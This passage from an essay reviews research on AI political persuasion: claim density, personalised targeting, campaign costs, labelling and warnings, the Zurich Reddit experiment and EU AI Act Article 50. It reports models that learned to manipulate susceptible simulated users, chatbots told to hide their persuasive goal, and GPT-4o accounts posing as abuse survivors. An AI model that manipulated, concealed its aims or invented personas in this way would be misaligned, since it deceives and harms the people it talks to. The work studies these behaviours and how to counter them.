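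Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. A model might also use guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it. The count of tactics was not very exact either. The language model that counted them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but was only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

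Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about findings based on British participants, including most of the evidence on information density.

The study supports the idea that AI can change minds without guilt trips or scare stories. It didn't measure manipulation by overload or omission, so it can't rule out either.

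### Convinced or overwhelmed?

Outside experts have drawn different lessons from the research. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the political scientist Ethan Porter says facts "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion" even when they conflict with what people already believe. The philosopher Adina Roskies is also encouraged, but warns that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". In heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, the AI researcher Hendrik Heuer finds it reassuring that information matters so much, but Felix Simon of the University of Oxford replies that the methods that make a model more persuasive also make it less accurate.

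The best argument on the optimistic side starts from the finding that facts persuaded people more than moral framing did. In the contest with experts, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so people weren't just impressed by length. Once the researchers slowed the AI down, it did about as well as a coached debater, and we don't accuse debaters of manipulation for preparing well. We also don't check every claim in a newspaper or a televised debate, because we assume that most of them are right, and most of what these chatbots said was right too.

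The best reply is that good reasons are supposed to move people more than bad ones, and the participants showed little sign of this. The number of claims the bus campaign sent our voter the night before the vote, forty, is quite realistic. In the contest with experts, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation of roughly 15 minutes, or one every 25 seconds or so, and unlike the campaign's claims, not all of them were true. At that rate, she can't look them up and may not even have time to consider whether they matter.

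I think this reply is partly right, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning badly from reasoning well with bad evidence. A juror who believes a skilfully forged document may be reasoning well from bad evidence. Similarly, a voter who can't tell a true passenger figure from a false one may only lack the means to check it. Giving her a false figure still wrongs her, but her believing it doesn't show that the chatbot has overwhelmed her. Better evidence of that would be if weak or barely relevant claims moved her as much as strong ones, since she can judge relevance without looking anything up. None of these experiments varied the strength of the claims while keeping their number the same.

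The other evidence is just as hard to interpret. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, who had the most to learn but were also the least able to spot a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with people listening to reasons. The third is a mental shortcut, and a chatbot that relied on it would come close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

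How long the effects last might help answer this question, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If AI had changed minds merely by overwhelming people, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did, and it didn't. This supports the optimists, but only weakly, because so little of either effect remained.

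*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) provides slight evidence against the idea that AI persuades by making people think carefully. In the study, language models held interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder about controversial American issues, but these were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message, so the evidence conflicts on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive.

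Giving someone many relevant facts is not rational persuasion when a substantial share of them are false, because rational persuasion requires accurate reasons. One-sidedness matters less if, as with the barrister, the listener expects it and will hear the other side. She must also have a real opportunity to examine the reasons, so a chatbot that presents them too quickly for that falls short even if every claim is true. The most persuasive systems in these experiments do not meet this standard. A slower chatbot that made only accurate claims and was open about its purpose could meet it, and might still be useful to a campaign, since the slowed AI did as well as trained debaters.

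### An experiment that could separate them

To find out whether people are convinced or overwhelmed, researchers would have to vary the quality of the claims and the time people have to consider them, while keeping the number of claims fixed. Suppose a chatbot makes thirty claims for the bus tax. Half the participants get claims that independent judges have rated as strong, and the other half get claims of the same length and tone that the judges have rated as weak or barely relevant. Within each half, some people receive the claims at an AI system's usual speed, while others receive the same words slowly, with time to think and a link for checking each claim.

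If AI convinces people, the strong claims should move them much more than the weak ones, and extra time to think should do little to reduce the effect of the strong ones. If it overwhelms them, the weak claims should work nearly as well as the strong ones at full speed, and both effects should shrink when people have time to think. Another group could receive the strong claims along with the best facts against the tax, which would show how much of the effect depended on omitting those facts.

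The contest with experts came close to this. But when the researchers slowed the AI down, they also shortened its messages, and the number of claims fell by two-thirds. The AI's lead may have vanished because people had fewer reasons to consider or because they had more time to consider them.

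## Does personal targeting matter, and does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Experiments give only weak support to the idea that a message fitted to one person is more persuasive than one written for everybody. Many proposals to regulate AI persuasion assume that it is, and their supporters have in mind cases like the appeal to loneliness, in which the chatbot used something it knew about our voter. It is also doubtful that AI changes minds as much in ordinary life as it does in paid studies.

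### Experiments that found a gain

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to write messages such as an iPhone advert for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They tested the messages on 1,788 people in total. Extraverts tended to prefer the advert written for extraverts, and people open to new experiences tended to prefer the one written for them. Tailoring to agreeableness made no difference. In the strictest test, 320 people each saw only one phone advert and one politician's speech about climate change. Participants rated a message as more effective when it matched their personality or politics, but they weren't significantly more willing to pay for the phone or give money to the politician.

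*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied on ratings. In four studies, British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political adverts from 1 to 5 and took a test of openness to experience. With real Facebook adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between advert and reader lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. With adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open readers, the effect was only 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3, the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

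Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a much bigger number in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. Against GPT-4 without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The facts did not measurably help human opponents.

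The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. That gain was 48.7%, with a margin of error from a small loss to more than a doubling. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. They think their study was probably too small to settle whether the data helped.

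*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still cites the larger number, 81.2%, as the gain from personalisation and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its own experiment used only personalised messages to persuade people, so it can't show whether personalisation helped.

### Experiments that found little or none

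Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested single messages of about 200 words on 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote some messages for a general audience, tailored some to between one and nine of the reader's characteristics, and tailored others to characteristics the reader didn't have. Averaged over four issues, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the generic message was clearly more persuasive. Tailoring a message to nine characteristics worked no better than tailoring it to one.

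Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what groups such as young religious Democrats believe, or have known only stereotypes of them and put readers off. Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment didn't prove personalisation useless. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later work to find some advantage.

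Hackenburg and colleagues later tested personalisation with richer data and whole conversations. They gave models each person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. In more elaborate versions, they added nine demographic and political facts and used all the data to train either the chatbot or the reward model that chose its replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points. Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites another experiment in which matching a model's rhetoric to the reader's party brought no consistent benefit.

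| Experiment | What the model knew | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, values or politics | Mostly matched against mismatched messages | Higher ratings, weaker effect on willingness to pay |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Matched against mismatched adverts | Slightly higher ratings |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Human opponent without data | Odds up 81.2% |
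| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | The same | GPT-4 without data | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | Generic message | No gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and up to nine facts | Chatbot without data | Up 0.43 points |

### Why the results differ

Whether tailoring appears to work depends largely on what the tailored message is compared with. A message matched to the reader will usually persuade better than one written for the opposite type of person, even if a good generic message would do better than both. This happened in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment when the issue was support for NATO. Correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 points, wrongly tailored ones by 0.96, and the generic message by 8.37. Most of the evidence from Matz, Simchon and their colleagues compares matched messages with mismatched ones.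 So does *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which tests whether people can resist targeted adverts.

The studies that found gains also tended to ask people how persuasive a message was rather than measure whether it changed their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings with a meta-analysis that found a moderate correlation, 0.41, between them and people's attitudes or intentions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites other research in which perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate. An extravert can enjoy a lively phone advert without deciding to buy the phone, so the results that measure opinion directly deserve more weight.

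If our voter mentions her rent, a chatbot with no file on her can start talking about rent. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing about her before the conversation starts, and adapting to her during it may be worth more. Personal data seemed to help more in Salvi's debates, possibly because GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the long lists of facts that other chatbots used.

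These experiments also test only one kind of targeting, in which each voter gets a specially written message. A campaign can instead choose which voters see which of its existing messages. Hackenburg and Margetts cite work by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which choosing messages by demographics and politics worked better than sending everyone the same one, though only on some issues. Choosing recipients also saves a campaign from paying to reach people who have already decided.

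Perhaps the biggest gap in this research is that the experiments gave models only a person's age, party, personality scores or opinion on one issue. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year may have a record of her money worries, her quarrels with her sister and her complaints about empty evenings. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) comes closer to this because it builds profiles from people's past writing. It uses them to predict whether an argument will persuade someone, but doesn't test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has such a profile. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) suggests that replies to abusive posts can be more persuasive when they are tailored to their context. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), on chatbots that secretly adapt to bodily signals, still describes the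 wider evidence as divided.

An average can also hide effects on the people most at risk. In the training experiments with simulated users, models learned to manipulate the susceptible 2% and behave well with everyone else. A chatbot that did this to real voters might badly mislead a few of them, even if its average gain from personal data was well under a point. The case for a law against exploiting loneliness or depression therefore doesn't depend on personalisation working on most people, though the case for a law against personalisation in general probably does.

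### Getting people to listen

Experiments pay people to read or listen to messages, but campaigns can't count on voters' attention. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who held that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Nearly all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance. Simon thinks changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention.

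The political chatbots in the last section were most persuasive in long conversations full of information, which people are least likely to tolerate in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and that they trust the AI as a source by default.

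Most experiments also present only one side. Our voter will hear from the tax's opponents, her neighbour and the local paper. In the conspiracy experiments, a single corrective conversation reversed the effect of a misleading one. People who have heard an argument for years may also be harder to persuade. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at the topics on which people had the strongest opinions, they could no longer show that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human.

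The effects also fade. In Hackenburg's first study, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month, and the longer follow-up of the contest with experts found that much less remained. This fading matters less to a campaign that sends its messages the night before a vote than to one that hopes to change residents' views on public transport.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material. In their first experiment, 5,198 people talked to a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher both argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment on three issues, real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds were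 at least as persuasive as the chatbot.

That seems to conflict with the finding that a chatbot moved Trump voters about four times as far as adverts had in earlier elections. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and adverts in the same experiment, which is a fairer comparison, though their experiment covered different questions.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter in real life. For adverts, they started from the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would survive on YouTube, where people are waiting for another video to start. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one persuaded person for every 2,000 viewers. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter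 would cost $100.

For chatbots, most of the cost was in recruiting people to talk. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook-style adverts through Meta and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. They assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive, so one conversation in 20 would persuade somebody. At $3.68 per conversation, that is about $74 for each person persuaded. Offering people a dollar to chat, or recruiting them from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, was cheaper.

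| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Simon quotes the published range of $48 to $75 as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. But in the comparison, chatbots keep 100% of their laboratory effect and adverts only 1%. If adverts kept 14%, the experts' median, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Adverts become the cheapest option once they keep slightly more than 2%. They would look even cheaper at Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views.

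Some difference between the two assumptions is reasonable, because a person who has chosen to start a conversation is probably paying more attention than one waiting for a video. Chen and colleagues also point out that real campaigns usually have tiny effects and that experts overestimate them. But a hundredfold difference is hard to defend, and they concede that the figure for chatbots may be too generous. Also, a "persuaded voter" here is only someone who now supports a policy and may not vote on it.

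The more useful finding is that only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes if every American adult on a list of 130 million saw the same offer. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win about 5,500 votes.

### Looking for effects in real campaigns

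Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, someone should have noticed by now. In the November 2026 US midterms, one campaign used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and a few hundred long conversations. Even if the chatbot had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assume on everyone who replied, the campaign would gain about 85 supporters.

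He also looks at the election results. Republican-affiliated groups paid for most of the AI-made adverts, so if those adverts had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But in key races, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is good evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and Democrats might have won by slightly more without the adverts. AI-generated pictures also may not improve an advert's argument, so the failure of these adverts is weak evidence about chatbots that argue.

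Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports some evidence on the other side. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's readers hadn't signed up for an experiment, but they had come to a place where members invite others to argue with them, so this study also doesn't show that AI can get the attention of people who aren't looking for an argument. Linch still ranks current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, because its real-world effects seem so modest.

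The people who run influence operations are highly motivated and have few scruples, and AI is making their work easier. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor at a Russian state outlet used it to produce articles in bulk. DiResta concludes that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of such campaigns, but that it is uncertain whether they affect public opinion.

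Tadepalli is more dismissive. He cites OpenAI's first report on the subject, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. That report is now old. His more recent example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued against American export controls. He doubts that they convinced anyone, but he has no measurement of their effect.

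An episode from October 2026 shows how an operation might get around the problem of attention. A probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account, and researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the claim to people who asked about it, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Little reliable information was online yet to contradict it. Brandt thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. Nobody has shown that the video changed any votes, but a voter who heard the claim from her usual assistant had less reason to suspect propaganda than one who saw it on social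 media.

### Why small effects could still matter

A small persuasive effect can decide a close election. Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching adverts to personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who saw them. This probably overstates the effect, because they count anyone who rates the advert above the middle of the scale as persuaded. But even an effect of half a percentage point would be 50 votes if 10,000 people vote on the bus tax. That could decide the result, and no opinion poll would detect it.

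If both campaigns have equally good chatbots, their effects may roughly cancel out. Unequal access is therefore a bigger concern than persuasion itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls the best post-training could gain a substantial advantage, although their results with a model small enough to run on a laptop suggest that smaller groups could catch up. Simchon and colleagues expect the benefits to go to whoever can deliver messages to the most people, which favours platforms and rich campaigns whatever model they use.

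There is more reason to worry about assistants that people already consult. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbots in March 2025, and they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. An assistant already has its users' attention and can repeat a slant every day, so it matters less that persuasive effects fade. If a slant changed the mind of one daily user in a thousand, it would change 121,000 minds. We don't know whether any assistant is changing minds this way. The companies that run assistants could find out much more easily than outside researchers, who can't see most conversations or vary the answers at random.

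### Does a failed attempt violate autonomy?

Suppose our voter reads the appeal to loneliness, is unmoved and votes no. The earlier autonomy argument concerns a persuader who changes someone's evaluation, and hers hasn't changed. She reasoned for herself, so it seems more accurate to say that the campaign tried to violate her autonomy than that it did.

The campaign may still have wronged her. It searched her private conversations for a weakness and tried to use her own reasoning to carry out its plan, which is wrong according to Renzo's Kantian argument. Noggle's early definition of manipulation also covers attempts, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. On Klenk's account, manipulation depends on how the persuader chose the method, so a campaign can't excuse its chatbot by pointing out that hardly anyone replied.

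Whether manipulation succeeds affects how serious the wrong is and what may be done to prevent it. A government that wants to restrict AI messages to protect elections needs evidence that they can distort elections. But if it wants to stop companies from searching people's chats for weaknesses, it can object to the practice itself, even if it seldom works.

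## Does disclosure make AI influence acceptable?

Suppose the campaign puts an honest notice above its appeal to loneliness, telling our voter that an AI system wrote the message, that the campaign paid for it to win her vote, and that she is receiving it because her old chats suggest she is lonely. If manipulation is hidden influence, the message should no longer be manipulative, though it would probably no longer work either. Laws on AI influence usually require much less, often only disclosure that AI is involved.

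### What a persuader can disclose

A persuader can disclose that a machine is speaking, who pays for it, what it aims to achieve, why it contacted this person, and which technique it is using. Philosophers who define manipulation don't list the disclosures they would require, so the table's entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Definition | What the campaign would have to disclose | Would that be enough? |
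|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Aim, reason for contact and technique, plus the machine and the payer if she doesn't know | Yes |
| Undermines reason | The technique, if knowing it helps her to reason | Not if she has no time to use the knowledge |
| Trickery | Whatever the trick depends on, such as who pays | Only if the false belief or misplaced emotion goes away |
| Pressure | Nothing | No |
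| Induced mistake | Whatever would prevent the mistake | Sometimes, but rarely when the cause is pressure |
| Indifference | Nothing | No, because the campaign still chose its method carelessly |
| No definition | All five would help | It makes the case less clear but leaves other features in place |

The hidden-influence view is the only one on which disclosure can always make AI influence acceptable, and even then the disclosure must meet a high standard. Susser and colleagues ask whether the person could easily become aware of the influence, so a sentence on page 30 of the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

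Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A patient whose doctor admits to earning a fee from a treatment may worry that refusing it would look like an accusation.

### Telling people that a machine is speaking

Labelling text as machine-written does little to reduce its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provided early evidence of this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. Participants read one of these answers and then judged one of two cases. In one, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards a single person. In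 the other, someone can save them by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

The advice moved people's judgments in whichever direction it pointed, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether people were told it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor". Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. The team analysed only the 767 of its 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. That is reasonable in a study about knowing the source, but the groups may have differed in other ways as a result. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, later found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as expert advice did, though not on every decision.

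Labeling political messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

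Other studies do find that people think less of AI-written text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that a label made a news article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. As with personalised adverts, what people say about a message poorly predicts whether it changes their minds.

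*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most relevant test for chatbots. In it, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the facts prompt from Hackenburg's experiments. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a card before the conversation and a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was an AI system. The label probably failed to reduce persuasion because people already knew they were talking to an AI system. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

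### Telling people what the machine is trying to do

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label and a fuller notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The notice stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more in their heads, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the notice caused these differences. It may have been the admission that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, which few real campaigns would volunteer.

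*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a much vaguer warning had a similar effect. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some of the 3,208 American participants read that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the shift in their opinions by about 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable additional effect.

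The result does not show that half of the original effect was manipulation. A sensible listener gives less weight to evidence from someone arguing for one side, as a jury does with a barrister, because the evidence left out probably points the other way. But people may also have dismissed good arguments. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether warnings make people reject false or irrelevant claims more than true and relevant ones, which Orchinik and Rand leave to future work.

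Warnings may also matter less when a conversation is about facts. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made only a small difference, possibly none. That would be a good result if it held up, since a true reason should still persuade people who know that someone wants them to accept it.

Biased writing suggestions are harder to guard against. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools, some with an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. The views of those who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the views of people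 who wrote alone. This happened even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, their views moved towards the assistant's. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the suggestions had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, and telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

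Warnings seem to work for chatbots but not for writing assistants, perhaps because someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her can treat it as an opponent. A writing assistant gives her nobody to argue with, and she may come to believe what she has written because she wrote it. Williams-Ceci mentions this explanation among several and says the experiments weren't designed to test which is right. The wording of the warnings may also explain the difference, since nobody has tried the same warning in both settings.

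Hidden influence may be quite weak in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of them. In the writing experiments, by contrast, everyone was writing about the topic on which the assistant was biased.

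### Exposing tactics during the conversation

Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning at the moment of influence, next to the biased words. Smith and colleagues tested a similar warning in a chatbot rather than a writing assistant. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small tag under each manipulative reply that labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative words, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

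People who saw these notices moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't see them. That is a much larger reduction than the general warnings achieved. Some of it may be due to embarrassment, because few people like to tell a researcher that a chatbot misled them despite a warning.

People who knew about the manipulation didn't always resist it. They carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Their intention to follow its advice also fell less than their opinion of its ethics. Similarly, research on manipulative posts cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that training people to spot emotional manipulation made them better at spotting it, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

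The interface could identify the chatbot's tactics because the chatbot wrote down its plan before each reply. A real manipulator wouldn't share its plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, while a language model hardly agreed with them at all. If trained people can't agree on which tactic a message uses, a law requiring persuaders to name their tactics would be very hard to enforce.

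### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of undisclosed AI persuasion is a secret experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The experiment lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not ask its moderators or members for permission.

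404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and another a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their history so that the first could tailor its argument. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. A delta records only what someone said at the time, and nobody checked later whether these people still held their new views.

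The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's members in April. In their post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators complained that the researchers, after getting the ethics commission's approval for arguments based on values, had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers replied that labelling the comments would have made the study unfeasible, that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The information scientist Casey Fiesler disagreed, and in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) she calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've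 ever seen".

The university's ethics commission investigated, gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including consultation with online communities. At first it defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university also said its committee had warned the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", but that the committee's recommendations weren't binding. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about the profiling.

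The labelling experiments suggest that an AI label might not have made the comments' arguments less persuasive. But it would have shown readers that the life stories were invented. When someone says that he survived abuse and doesn't feel traumatised, his experience is part of the evidence, and if he doesn't exist, there is no such evidence. The labelling experiments mostly used messages built from factual claims, which are true or false whoever states them. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would have more effect on messages that sound personal and human.

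Undisclosed AI can also harm people it never addresses. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members of the forum would still trust that they were talking to people. Members who suspect that any moving story could be AI-generated may ignore a true one. This harm is a good reason to require AI labels, even if the labels don't make anyone harder to persuade.

### What the law requires

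Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The chatbot in their experiment might have fallen under the exception, and labelling it had no effect.

Article 50 also requires marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and labelling deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The labelling duty doesn't apply to text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If the bus campaign has a volunteer check its AI-written leaflets and puts its name to them, it probably doesn't have to mention AI. People must also be told when a system is reading their emotions, but the Act's definition covers only systems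 that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The duty wouldn't cover a chatbot that works out from typed messages that our voter is lonely.

Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think EU rules on political advertising, which require some information about sponsors and targeting, would be a better model.

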